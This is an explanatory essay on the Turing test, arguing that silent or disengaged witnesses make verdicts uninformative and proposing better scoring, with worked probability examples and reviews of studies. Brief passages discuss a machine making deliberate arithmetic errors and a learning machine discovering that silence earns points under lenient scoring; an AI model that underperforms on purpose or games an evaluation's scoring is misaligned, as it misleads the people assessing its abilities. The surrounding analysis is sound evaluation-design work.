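# Why the Turing test tells us little when the participants do not engage, and how to design a better test

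## How Turing's imitation game works and what counts as passing

In the Turing test, a person exchanges typed messages with a machine and tries to tell whether it is a machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), under the name "imitation game", to replace the question of whether a machine can think with one that is easier to check. Researchers have since run it in many forms, and in some recent ones judges picked the machine as the human more often than they picked the real human. The significance of such a result depends on what happened in the conversation, especially on whether the participants gave each other anything to judge by.

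### The game of 1950

Turing began with a game for three people. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from a judge, whom Turing called the interrogator. The judge knows them only as X and Y, questions both, and at the end has to say which is the man and which is the woman. The answers are typed so that the judge can't hear their voices. The man tries to make the judge choose wrongly. If asked about the length of his hair, he may reply that it is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches. The woman tries to help the judge. Turing thought that her best strategy was probably to answer truthfully, though saying that she is the woman doesn't help, since the man can say the same.

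Then Turing put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the judge would "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between a man and a woman. He offered this question in place of "Can machines think?". Later in the paper a man takes the part of B, and modern versions usually leave sex out of the game. The machine and a person both present themselves as human, and the judge has to decide which is the person. Turing sometimes called the hidden partners "witnesses", and the term is still used.

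Turing's criterion compares two error rates. If judges go wrong in 40 of every 100 man-woman games, a machine does well enough if they also go wrong in about 40 of every 100 games against it. If the men are poor liars and the judges err only 15 times, the machine needs to fool them only about 15 times too. In the introduction to Turing and Copeland (2004), *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, a reprint of the paper, the philosopher Jack Copeland argues that the man-woman game is part of the scoring, though many later writers have treated it as a warm-up. Few experimenters have scored the game this way. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that did, with 37 games of each kind and no time limit. The machine was GPT-4-Turbo, a large language model (a program that learns to produce text from statistical patterns in a very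 large body of text), and all but one of the judges identified it correctly.

Copeland also points out that Turing offered a criterion for thinking, not a definition of it. Success in the game might be enough to show that a machine thinks, but failure would leave the question open. Turing explained that a man pretending to be a computer would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, yet nobody would conclude that he cannot think. A machine might likewise lose because it thinks differently from a person. The test therefore provides evidence mainly when the machine succeeds, so it matters a good deal what counts as success.

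Scholars disagree about whether Turing wanted anyone to run the game. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, reads it as a thought experiment, but experimenters have run it for decades.

### The prediction about the year 2000

Eight pages after the criterion, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. The judge would therefore be wrong at least 30 per cent of the time.

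This sentence is a forecast of where engineering would stand at the end of the century, though readers have often taken it for the pass mark. Turing did not write that a machine which got that far would have passed. The five minutes are also part of the forecast, since his description of the game sets no time limit. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, and Temtsin and colleagues both distinguish the forecast from a pass mark. The organisers of a 2014 contest used the forecast as their standard when they declared that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, a well-known announcement that Temtsin and colleagues trace to this confusion.

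The philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, that Turing told a radio audience in 1952 it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. That puts the date at 2052 or later. Unless he had changed his mind since 1950, he cannot have thought that misleading an average judge 30 per cent of the time in five minutes was the same as holding up under free questioning.

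### One witness or two

That broadcast was a BBC discussion between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, published as Turing and Braithwaite (1952), *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*. In it, Turing replaced the single judge with a jury whose members should not be experts on machines. The jury judges one witness at a time, "quite a number of times", and sometimes the witness is a man. If every witness were a machine, the jury could answer "machine" every time without reading the replies. To pass, the machine has to fool a "considerable proportion" of the jury, but Turing did not specify a number.

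Turing allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks" to seem more like a man, and he allowed the jury to ask anything. He said the jury's questions need not even be real questions, any more than questions in a law court are.

The two formats in use today come from these two versions. In a two-party test, the judge talks to one witness and says whether it is human or machine. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a two-party test with 500 participants, some of whom served as human witnesses while the rest judged. After five minutes of conversation, judges called the language model GPT-4 human in 54 per cent of games, its predecessor GPT-3.5 in 50 per cent, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 22 per cent. They called the real people human in only 67 per cent.

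In a three-party test, a judge talks to one human and one machine and has to say which is the human. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks it as the human. Jones and Bergen (2026) used this format in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, and UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes the set-up. Judges saw both conversations on a split screen and knew that one was with a person and the other with an AI. They decided after five minutes, or after fifteen in a separate replication. The language model GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular kind of person, had a win rate of 73 per cent. LLaMa-3.1-405B had a win rate of 56 per cent with the same instructions, and ELIZA had 23 per cent.

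Percentages from two-party and three-party tests do not mean the same thing. In a two-party test, the result depends heavily on how readily the judge says "human". A judge who says it to everyone gives the machine a perfect score, and one who never says it gives the machine zero, whatever the machine wrote. In a three-party test, both judges would still have to choose between two witnesses, so a general leaning towards trust or suspicion cancels out. Warwick and Shah (2016), in *Taking the Fifth Amendment in Turing's Imitation Game*, regard the three-party test as harder for machines. However, its result also depends on the human witness, and one who comes across as wooden can lead the judge to pick the machine. Jones and Bergen gave this as one reason for using a single witness in their 2024 experiment.

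### The pass marks

Experimenters need a numerical standard for passing. Turing's own criterion requires a second set of games, which hardly any of them run, so most use one of two substitutes.

Warwick and Shah use Turing's forecast to set the pass mark, so a machine passes if judges fail to identify it correctly in at least 30 per cent of its conversations. Jones and Bergen, in the 2024 study, call this benchmark arbitrary and doubt that Turing meant it as a definition of success. They prefer 50 per cent, because at that level judges do no better than chance at identifying the machine. In a three-party test, this means a win rate of at least 50 per cent.

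The choice of mark can decide whether a model passes. In an online game by Jannai and colleagues, summarised by Wellyanto and colleagues, more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. When the partner was a model, players were wrong 40 per cent of the time, which was enough for the models to pass by the first mark but not by the second.

A third decision, which matters most when a program writes nothing at all, is how to count the verdicts of judges who cannot make up their minds. Jones and Bergen made every judge choose between human and machine. In Warwick and Shah's contests, judges could also answer "unsure", which Warwick and Shah count as a point for the machine because they treat anything other than a correct identification as wrong. Suppose a machine receives three verdicts of "human", two of "unsure" and five of "machine". It scores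 30 per cent if "unsure" counts against it, which meets the 30 per cent mark but misses the 50 per cent mark. Counting "unsure" in its favour raises its score to 50 per cent, which meets both.

The 50 per cent mark is the better of the two, but Jones and Bergen point out that a machine can reach it either by imitating people very well or because the judges are guessing. They included ELIZA as a check. Judges spotted ELIZA well above chance, so they cannot all have been guessing. GPT-4 passed because its score of 54 per cent was statistically indistinguishable from chance, but it would have failed under a standard closer to Turing's comparison, since real people scored significantly higher, at 67 per cent.

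### Engagement and disengagement

None of these marks depends on what the participants wrote. Two games can end in the same verdict even if one contained a probing conversation and the other hardly any conversation. These games differ in engagement, which is the extent to which a participant's messages depend on what the other wrote and give the other something to judge by.

Suppose a judge asks a witness what she had for breakfast. She writes that she had toast, but burnt it, because her son had unplugged the toaster and she lost track of the time after restarting it. The judge asks why the smoke alarm didn't go off. She replies that it did, and that the neighbour came round. Her second answer makes sense only as a reply to that question about that breakfast, and each answer gives the judge a new detail to ask about. Suppose another witness answers the first question with "not much lol"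 and the second with "idk, why do you ask". Either reply would fit many other questions equally well, so after five minutes of this the judge has learned almost nothing.

That second witness is disengaged. Disengagement can be silence, stock replies, evasion or lack of effort, and the word describes the messages, whatever the reason for them. A bored student, a cautious person and a program with a dozen canned lines may all produce the same transcript. Judges can be disengaged too. A judge who types "hi", "how are you" and "cool" has asked for nothing that would help tell a person from a machine.

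A reply can meet one half of the definition without meeting the other. A bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question depends on the question but gives the judge very little to assess. A witness who pastes in three paragraphs about fishing whatever the judge asks supplies plenty of text, but none of it responds to the question. Full engagement needs both halves, and engagement comes in degrees. Warwick and Shah invent an exchange in which the judge asks "How old are you?" five times. The witness first calls the question a bit rude, then refuses to answer, saying that age is irrelevant, and finally sends only blanks. The first two replies are still about the question, while the blanks would have been the same whatever the judge had asked.

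A refusal, then, can be an engaged reply, as Turing's own sample dialogue shows. The judge asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the witness answers, "Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry." Most people would decline too, so the judge learns little from this reply alone. The judge then asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about thirty seconds the witness gives 105621, which is a hundred too low. (Turing suggests later in the paper that a machine would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose.) The witness also says that it plays chess, and when the judge describes a position with three pieces, it finds the mating move after fifteen seconds. Because the witness answers everything except the request for a sonnet, the judge has a wrong sum, two pauses and a correct chess move to consider.

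Turing later returned to sonnets with a deeper conversation. He noted that examiners already play the game without player B, in the viva voce (an oral examination), to discover whether someone understands a thing or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the witness has written a sonnet that opens with Shakespeare's line about a summer's day, and the judge asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The witness says it wouldn't scan. The judge suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, and the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The judge then gets the witness to agree that Mr Pickwick reminds one of Christmas, and points out that Christmas is a winter's day. The witness answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas. Nobody could have prepared that reply without knowing the question. Turing thought that if a machine's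 answers were this "satisfactory and sustained", even a sceptic such as Jefferson would hesitate to call the machine an easy contrivance.

A judge might write "human" after the conversation about the winter's day or after five minutes of replies like "not much lol". Both verdicts add the same amount to the machine's score, but we learn much less about the machine from the second.

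## The argument that disengagement makes the test uninformative

The complaint about five minutes of "not much lol" amounts to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A judge can tell a human from a machine only by differences between their messages.
2. The messages of a disengaged witness do not depend on its abilities.
3. Human witnesses sometimes disengage too.
4. So the verdict on a disengaged machine does not depend on the machine's abilities.

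In his 1950 paper, Turing considered that the machine's best strategy might be something other than imitating a person, but he thought it unlikely that this would make much difference and set the question aside. Giving the judge no useful evidence is one such strategy, and Warwick and Shah considered the extreme case, a program that writes nothing at all.

Strictly speaking, the conclusion follows even if people never disengage, because a judge who sees only blanks from both a brilliant machine and a useless one has to treat them alike. But if people never sent blanks, she would identify both as machines, and both would fail. Disengagement helps an incapable machine pass only to the extent that people disengage too, so the case against the test depends mostly on how often people do.

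### The most that any judge could achieve

In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) derives an exact form of the premise that judges rely on differences. The derivation is for software that tries to detect AI-written essays, but the same steps apply to conversation transcripts.

A transcript has one probability of occurring when the witness is a person and another when the witness is a machine. Suppose that half of the witnesses are machines and that the judge knows both probabilities for every transcript, which no real judge does. Her best policy is to name the kind of witness more likely to produce the transcript she reads. She is then wrong only when the other kind produced it. Each transcript therefore adds half of the smaller of its two probabilities to her error rate, because each kind makes up half of the witnesses.

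The smaller probabilities, added up over all transcripts, give the overlap between the lotteries, and the judge's error rate is half the overlap. Statisticians call 1 minus the overlap the total variation distance. It is 0 if the two lotteries are identical and 1 if no transcript could come from both. This gives:

best possible accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × (total variation distance)

Suppose witnesses only ever send one of two replies. People send "haha yes" 60 per cent of the time and "no, why?" 40 per cent of the time, while the machine sends them 90 and 10 per cent of the time. Adding the smaller probability for each reply, 60 and 10 per cent, gives an overlap of 0.7, so the distance is 0.3 and the best possible accuracy is 65 per cent. A cleverer judge can't do better, because the replies contain no other information.

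In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) build a formal version of the test on the same idea. They define a judge's "distinguishing advantage" as her accuracy minus one half, and a machine passes if this advantage is no larger than a small threshold that the experimenters choose. The largest advantage any judge could have is half the total variation distance.

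The formula assumes equal numbers of people and machines. If the numbers are unequal, one answer is more likely than the other before the judge reads anything. Schnell gives the example of a detector that correctly classifies 95 per cent of human essays and 95 per cent of AI essays. If AI wrote half of all the essays, 95 per cent of those the detector flags are AI-written. If AI wrote only 1 per cent of them, the figure drops to about 16 per cent. A three-party test guarantees equal numbers because every game has one human witness and one machine witness.

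An essay is finished before anyone inspects it, but a judge in a Turing test can ask more questions. Schnell explains that each way of questioning produces its own pair of lotteries, so a good judge chooses questions that people and machines answer differently, which increases the distance between the two lotteries. Schnell quotes Socrates' complaint in Plato's *Phaedrus* that written words give the same answer however one questions them. Likewise, a completely disengaged witness's half of the transcript stays the same whatever the judge asks, so her questions can help her only through the way people respond to them.

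### Messages that do not depend on ability

The premise about ability is trivially true for silence, since any program can send nothing. It is also true for a dozen stock lines sent in random order.

The argument is weaker for evasion. A program has to recognise a question to write "idk, why do you ask" in the right place. To refuse to write a sonnet but attempt a sum, as Turing's witness did, it has to identify which requests a person would refuse. A judge can find out how well a program does this by varying her questions. Evasive messages therefore usually carry some information about ability, though much less than direct answers would.

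Ability can also affect whether a witness disengages. A weak program may dodge a question because it has no answer, and a strong one because its developers told it to, but the judge sees the same behavior in both cases.

A program can also hide a lack of ability by reusing replies from real conversations. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* page describes a 2023 experiment by Müller, Brinkmann and colleagues, who found that machine impostors could avoid detection by imitating past interactions. They still think reciprocal interaction "should remain a powerful mechanism" for exposing bots. This is a good reason to define engagement by how much a message depends on what the partner wrote, not by how human it looks.

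### How often people disengage

Suppose that a machine never writes anything, and that human witnesses write nothing in a fraction *h* of their conversations. The only transcript that both can produce is the one in which the witness is silent. The machine produces it with probability 1 and people with probability *h*, so the overlap is *h* and the total variation distance is 1 − *h*. The formula then gives:

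best possible accuracy = 1/2 + (1 − *h*)/2 = 1 − *h*/2

Counting cases gives the same result. In a two-party test, the best judge says "human" to every witness who writes and "machine" to the rest. She is right about all the machines and a fraction 1 − *h* of the people, so her average accuracy is 1 − *h*/2. In a three-party test, she is right whenever the human writes. If neither witness writes, she guesses and is right half the time. Her accuracy is (1 − *h*) + *h*/2, which is again 1 − *h*/2.

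| Share of people who stay silent (*h*) | Best possible accuracy | Chance that a silent witness is a machine (two-party test) | Silent machine's win rate (three-party test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99% | 98% | 1% |
| 20% | 90% | 83% | 10% |
| 60% | 70% | 63% | 30% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If a machine always stays silent and only 2 per cent of people do, the best possible judge is right 99 per cent of the time, because a silent participant is almost certainly the machine. If 60 per cent of people stay silent, her accuracy falls to 70 per cent, the figure in Turing's forecast, even though the machine behaves in exactly the same way.

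The best judge is equally accurate in both formats but makes different mistakes. In the two-party test, a silent machine never fools her as long as some people write, because silence is always more likely to come from the machine. Her only mistake is to take silent people for machines. In the three-party test, each of her mistakes is a win for the machine, but its win rate reaches 50 per cent only if no human witness ever writes anything. A silent program can do better than this only if judges ignore silence as evidence or the scoring rule helps the machine, for example by counting "unsure" in its favour.

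Researchers working with real transcripts have run into the same problem. *HAL* (2026), which uses Jones and Bergen's three-party games to find out what makes a conversation seem human, excludes every game in which either conversation has fewer than 50 words, on the grounds that short conversations are "either obvious or uninformative". In terms of the example, they are obvious when *h* is small and uninformative when *h* is large.

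A judge cannot solve the problem just by collecting more messages. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that if human and machine text differ at all, the total variation distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows, but the proof assumes that the samples are independent. A silent program's tenth blank message is not a new sample in this sense, because the judge could have predicted it from the first nine. Waiting another ten minutes helps her only if some of the silent people start to type.

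Extra turns help when the witness responds and the judge can use the responses. In Mitropolsky and colleagues' experiments, a language model has to decide whether its partner is another copy of itself or a different model imitating it. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Claude was right 40 per cent of the time after one turn and 90 per cent of the time with three or more. Ministral 8B, a much smaller model, did no better with extra turns and still mistook Gemini for a copy of itself in nearly every game.

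### Human or machine, capable or incapable

The judge wants to know whether a witness is human. The people who run the test already know that, and usually use the judge's verdict as evidence of how capable the machine is. We will call anyone in this position an evaluator.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another, so a ratio of 1 means the evidence favours neither. Suppose a capable machine passes 50 per cent of its engaged conversations and an incapable one passes 5 per cent. A pass is then ten times more probable if the machine is capable. Suppose also that judges can only guess in disengaged conversations, so both machines pass 50 per cent of them.

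If half of the conversations are disengaged, the capable machine still passes 50 per cent of the time. The incapable machine passes in 5 per cent of the engaged conversations and 50 per cent of the disengaged ones, or 27.5 per cent overall. The likelihood ratio of a pass is now 50/27.5, or about 1.8.

| Share of conversations that are engaged | Capable machine passes | Incapable machine passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass (capable to incapable) | Likelihood ratio of a failure (incapable to capable) |
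|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 5% | 10 | 1.9 |
| Half | 50% | 27.5% | 1.8 | 1.45 |
| A fifth | 50% | 41% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| None | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |

Suppose an evaluator begins with even odds that the machine is capable. If all conversations are engaged, she should be 91 per cent confident after a pass. If only half of them are engaged, she should be 65 per cent confident, and if only a fifth are, 55 per cent. She then learns almost nothing from a pass, even though the capable machine's score is the same in all three cases.

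Repeating the game helps up to a point. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) stresses that Turing's test is statistical and depends on many verdicts from a jury. An evaluator needs about ten games to tell a pass rate of 50 per cent from one of 5 per cent, and hundreds to tell 50 per cent from 41 per cent. If every conversation is disengaged, both machines pass at the same rate, and playing more games will not separate them.

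In this example, the test becomes less informative mainly because a disengaged machine is assumed to pass half the time. That assumption is reasonable only if people disengage so often that disengagement doesn't help the judge tell them from machines. Suppose instead that people always engage, so that every disengaged machine fails. If the machines disengage in half of their conversations, the capable one passes 25 per cent of the time and the incapable one 2.5 per cent, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is still 10.

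The silent machine's win rates give the likelihood ratios for cases between these extremes. Suppose that, in a three-party test, the machines engage in half of their conversations and stay silent in the rest, with the other figures as before. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 8.5 if 2 per cent of people are silent and about 2.3 if 60 per cent are. A pass is therefore strong evidence of ability even from a machine that often disengages, as long as few of the people in the test do.

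The example also assumes that engaged conversation separates capable machines from incapable ones, and Mitropolsky and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Nine language models imitated and judged one another in 2,160 games. In more than half of the games across the main experiment and a variant of it, judges asked at least one question about a subject such as mathematics, logic, science or code, or requested an explanation. The scores ranked the models in much the same order as standard benchmarks do, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at the top and Ministral 8B at the bottom. The scores depend on skill at judging as well as imitating, and the models imitated each other rather than people, so the result may not carry over to the ordinary Turing test. But it suggests that verdicts can reflect ability when judges ask probing questions.

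### Why a failure can tell us just as little

A failure is weak evidence even if everyone engages. In the example, the capable machine fails half of its engaged conversations and the incapable one fails 95 per cent, so a failure is only 1.9 times as probable if the machine is incapable. Disengagement also lowers this ratio towards 1.

When the people always engage, a pass keeps its value as evidence even if the machines sometimes disengage, but a failure loses some of its value. If the machines disengage half the time and always fail when they do, the capable machine fails 75 per cent of its games and the incapable one 97.5 per cent. The likelihood ratio of a failure is then 1.3, lower than the 1.45 in the table.

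The silent machine is the extreme case. When only 2 per cent of people are silent, the judge can identify silent machines almost perfectly. But a brilliant program with a broken connection gets the same verdict as a computer with no program on it, so the evaluator learns nothing from a correct verdict about what the machine can do. Copeland discounted failures because a machine might think differently from a person, but a machine might also fail because it never showed the judge how it thinks.

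A machine's instructions can have a similar effect. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 557 games from Jones and Bergen's three-party experiment. In some of them, the machine had a persona prompt, which told a language model what kind of person to play and how to write. Human judges correctly picked out the person in 69 per cent of the games without a persona prompt and in 40 per cent of the games with one. ELIZA and GPT-4o played only without a persona, so they may account for part of the gap. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B played under both conditions with the same underlying abilities. An evaluator who saw only the games without a persona would have underestimated how well these two models could pass for people.

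### Encoding failure and readout failure

A judge might be unable to tell a human from a machine for two reasons. In an encoding failure, the messages contain no difference to find, as would happen if humans and machines all sent blanks. In a readout failure, the messages differ, but the judge does not notice or use the difference. The formula for the best possible accuracy deals only with encoding, because it assumes a judge who uses every difference.

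Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, devised an experiment that separates the two. They used eight of the Strange Stories, short tales about subjects such as deception, irony and misunderstanding that psychologists use to test whether someone can work out what a character is thinking. People and OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 answered the open question at the end of each story. Zhao and colleagues kept only answers that earned full marks, then paired human and machine answers to the same story, which gave them 119 pairs for GPT-4 and 120 for GPT-5.

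Of the 3,824 human judges, 1,904 saw a GPT-4 pair and 1,920 saw a GPT-5 pair. Each read one story and one pair of answers and made one decision. Half had to say which answer came from the AI, and the other half which came from the person. The two models also judged the pairs that contained their own answers.

Zhao and colleagues report the results as sensitivity, or *d′*, which measures how well judges tell the answers apart, separately from any general preference for the first or second answer. A sensitivity of 0 is chance performance. A judge with no such preference and a sensitivity of 1 would be right about 69 per cent of the time. A negative value means the judge tends to choose the wrong answer.

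| | GPT-4 answers | GPT-5 answers |
|---|---|---|
| People looking for the AI's answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People looking for the human's answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| The model itself looking for the AI's answer | 0.79 | 2.09 |
| The model itself looking for the human's answer | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| Accuracy of a statistical classifier | 98.3% | 92.5% |

For judges with no preference for either position, the human figures correspond to roughly 75 and 71 per cent accuracy with GPT-4, and 65 and 55 per cent with GPT-5. The classifier in the last row was a simple statistical model that used twelve features of the text, such as length, typing errors and punctuation. It did slightly worse on GPT-5, so the newer model's answers were somewhat harder to tell from human ones. But at 92.5 per cent it still did far better than people, so when people could barely pick out the human answer from a GPT-5 pair, this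 was mostly a readout failure.

GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and the judges rightly took length as a sign of AI. GPT-5's answers were no longer than people's, but they had more punctuation and fewer typos. Many judges went wrong by continuing to rely on length. Judges who often used chatbots were better at identifying GPT-5's answers, perhaps because they had learned what to look for.

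The judges in this experiment read single answers and could not ask anything, so it was much less than a conversation. The experiment also clearly shows that a test can identify a machine without measuring its ability. Every answer had earned full marks, so the classifier found only differences in style, and a machine could answer all eight questions correctly and still be identified by its punctuation.

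Readout failure also happens in live conversation. In the 557 games that Hager and colleagues reanalysed, the human judges were right 55 per cent of the time. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, was right 89 per cent of the time given only the witnesses' messages from the same games, so the messages contained a good deal that the judges had missed. However, GPTZero was right only 59 per cent of the time against ELIZA, so it seems to recognise the writing of language models rather than of machines in general. Hager and colleagues also left out the shortest dialogues, so the result does not extend to witnesses who wrote next to nothing.

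Better judges, or software that helps them, can reduce readout failure, but they can't reduce an encoding failure caused by disengagement, because only the witnesses can provide the missing information.

### A single word can be an engaged reply

The number of words in a reply is a poor measure of engagement, even though many disengaged replies are short. The psychologists McCoy and Ullman (2018) show why with an experiment in *A Minimal Turing Test*. They asked people to imagine standing with a smart robot before a judge, who would spare whichever of them seemed human. The person and the robot could each give the judge one word from an English dictionary.

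The 936 contestants gave 428 different words. The most common was "love", given by 134 of them, followed by "compassion", "human" and "please". McCoy and Ullman then sorted the words into ten groups by meaning, took the most common word from each group and paired each with every other. A further 2,084 people each judged one pair, such as "mercy" and "banana", by saying which word they thought came from the human. On average, 70 per cent of the judges who saw a pair chose the same word. All ten words had come from people, so this figure measures how far the judges agreed, not how often they were right.

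McCoy and Ullman define the strength of a word as a likelihood ratio, the probability that a human would give it divided by the probability that a robot would. The ideal judge picks the stronger of the two words. "Poop" did best against the other words. "Robot" did worst, and "human" also did badly, although it was the third most common choice. McCoy and Ullman suggest that the judges expected real people to avoid "human" because it was an obvious word for a robot to choose.

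A contestant who thinks this through has to consider what the judge will expect, what a robot would say and what the robot might expect people to say. The resulting word responds to the judge's request and gives the judge some evidence, so it meets both parts of the definition of engagement. Even "lol", which was one of the words contestants gave, may be a considered choice when a person has one chance to prove that she is human, but it is a stock reply when she gives it to ten different questions in a row.

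In a one-word test, though, the judge cannot ask a follow-up question. Anyone who has read McCoy and Ullman's results could write a program that answers "poop", and the judge would have no way to find out whether the program understood why that word works.

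## Programs that say nothing

McCoy and Ullman's contestants had one word to convince a judge that they were human. In a few real Turing tests, the machine sent no words or almost none, and the judge still did not identify it as a machine. Warwick and Shah, who ran these tests, argue from the results that a machine could pass the Turing test simply by staying silent.

### Four conversations

These three-party tests lasted five minutes. On the score sheet, the judge marked the witness on each side of the screen separately as "human", "machine" or "unsure", and so did not have to choose between the two.

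One of the conversations took place at the Royal Society on 7 June 2014, in the contest whose organisers announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. In it, another chatbot, Cleverbot, sent the judge six blank messages. The judge wrote "good day", asked whether no response was an answer, remarked that silence is golden, typed "shhh" and finally complimented Cleverbot on its conversation.

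The other three come from a contest at the University of Reading on 12 October 2008, where a program called Brother Jerome took part in 12 tests and received four "unsure" verdicts. Warwick and Shah print three of those conversations, each with a different judge. All four judges in the table answered "unsure".

| Machine and judge | What the machine sent | The judge's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Cleverbot, 2014 | Blanks | Joked about the silence |
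| Brother Jerome, a Microsoft consultant | Blanks and two short messages | Reported "test failed technical issues" |
| Brother Jerome, a teenager | Blanks | Asked if the witness was having computer trouble |
| Brother Jerome, a Chinese man | Blanks, a full stop and "Tell me more..." | Complained of getting too little information |

Warwick and Shah attribute the silences to technical problems. The Cosmos article *Computers ‘cheat’ the Turing test by staying silent* also reported that the machines had malfunctioned, so despite the headline no computer had cheated. As far as Warwick and Shah know, no judge has ever classified a silent machine as either a human or a machine.

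Only two of the four machines were completely silent, and the other two left clues. Brother Jerome told the Microsoft consultant that it was just messing with his head, in a message with a stray backslash before each apostrophe. That is a common programming error but an unlikely typing error. The consultant had also asked how the witness's day had been "so far". Nearly four minutes later, Brother Jerome replied, "So far but no further?" This looks like a program reusing the judge's words without understanding them. The consultant was the most accurate judge of the 2008 contest, yet he attributed the whole exchange to a fault.

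The timing of the blanks may have been a clue that Brother Jerome was a program. In the teenager's conversation, the log shows a blank from Brother Jerome 31 or 32 seconds after each of the teenager's three messages. A person who was ignoring him would be very unlikely to send blanks at such regular intervals. The software may have added these entries to the log without showing them to the teenager, but the Chinese judge did see something like this, because he told Brother Jerome that it had sent "a blank line". The failures in these conversations were therefore partly readout failures.

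### How a stone could pass

Under Warwick and Shah's scoring, a machine earns a point when a judge answers "unsure", and it passes with three points out of ten. They argue that a judge who faces a silent witness has no evidence to judge by, so the honest answer is "unsure". A machine can therefore pass without writing anything.

This would not take a clever program, and Warwick and Shah point out that the organisers could even remove the computer. They conclude that if passing the test meant a machine could think, we would have to agree that stones and rocks think too, which they regard as a serious flaw in the test. By the same rule, Brother Jerome's four "unsure" verdicts in 12 tests gave it 33 per cent, enough to pass. They call it churlish to suggest that it really passed, but maintain that it did if the rule is applied rigorously.

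They also imagine a more sophisticated silent machine that declines to answer because the question is rude or inane. Judges do ask such questions. At the 2006 Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots, a journalist asked a program called Jabberwacky "Is it safe?" four times, quoting the film *Marathon Man*. Jabberwacky answered, but a sensible person might have ignored him.

Ignoring the judge is different from sending nothing for five minutes. If a witness chats freely about the weather and goes quiet only when the judge repeats himself, its silence depends on what he wrote, and he can check this by changing the subject. A program that never replies is silent whatever he writes, as a stone would be. That an intelligent machine might stay quiet selectively is therefore no reason to think that a machine that is always quiet is intelligent.

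### Counting "unsure" as a point for the machine

Under Warwick and Shah's rule, a silent witness scores 100 per cent if every judge answers "unsure", even if the witness is a stone. A program that talks cannot do better and will usually do much worse. Warwick and Shah mention that Cleverbot and Brother Jerome were the weakest conversationalists in their contests, so breaking down probably gave them better scores than talking would have. Because the rule rewards silence in this way, there is good reason to change the scoring, whatever one thinks of the test.

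Turing's forecast gives the rule some support, since a judge who answers "unsure" has not made the right identification. But his criterion was whether the judge would decide wrongly as often as in the man-woman game, and a judge who cannot decide has not decided wrongly. In the 1952 broadcast, which Warwick and Shah quote at the start of their paper, he required that a considerable proportion of the jury be "taken in by the pretence". Warwick and Shah write that the judge who complained of too little information "was not fooled", but they still count his verdict in the machine's favour.

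If the judges had been forced to say which of their two witnesses was the human, Cleverbot would have lost, because its judge had already marked the other witness as human. Brother Jerome's score is less certain. Warwick and Shah mention no judge who took it for a person, so we assume that the other eight verdicts were all "machine". Brother Jerome would then need all four undecided judges to choose it over a real person to reach the 30 per cent mark, since three wins in 12 would be only 25 per cent. If those judges tossed coins, this would happen one time in 16, and its average score would be 17 per cent. They would probably do better than chance, since they could compare it with the other witness.

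A forced choice helps less in a two-party test, where the judge sees only the silent witness. If she decides by tossing a coin, she will call a stone human half the time, which is enough for it to pass by either pass mark. To prevent this, judges have to treat silence as evidence of a machine, and it is strong evidence as long as few people are silent.

How often people fall silent depends partly on the equipment. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first Loebner Prize contest, held in Boston in 1991, where Shieber was a referee. The programs worked, but three of the five computers set up for the human witnesses could not connect to the judges' terminals, so a blank screen that afternoon would have pointed to a person. In 2008, the consultant and the teenager both suspected a technical fault. Because a fault can silence either kind of witness, "unsure" was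 a reasonable answer.

Gonçalves argues in Turing's defence that Turing admitted only machines that nobody had engineered specifically to pass, which would exclude the stone. In a 1951 lecture, Turing discussed teaching a machine through selected experiences, and warned that choosing them so that the machine developed into a form fixed in advance would be "a gross form of cheating". Writing a program to stay silent would presumably count as cheating too. But a machine that learned from experience might discover that silence earns points, and Gonçalves's condition would not exclude it. The organisers could still remove the incentive to stay silent by no longer giving points for "unsure".

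The argument about silence also rests on only four printed conversations, although the experiments involved more than 80 judges and 70 hidden humans (Shah, 2016, *The Turing test is more than mere theatre*). Warwick and Shah chose to print only conversations in which the judge failed to identify the machine, though they know of no silent machine that a judge did identify. Even if half of all judges would identify a silent machine, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that four in a row would fail to do so. These judges were also not expecting silence. If programmers began to use it as a strategy, judges would soon hear of it and grow suspicious.

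### Identifying the silent witness by elimination

Warwick and Shah acknowledge that a silent machine can still be identified in a three-party test, because a judge who is certain that one witness is human can deduce that the other is the machine. They reply that judges often assess each machine on its own performance rather than reasoning this way.

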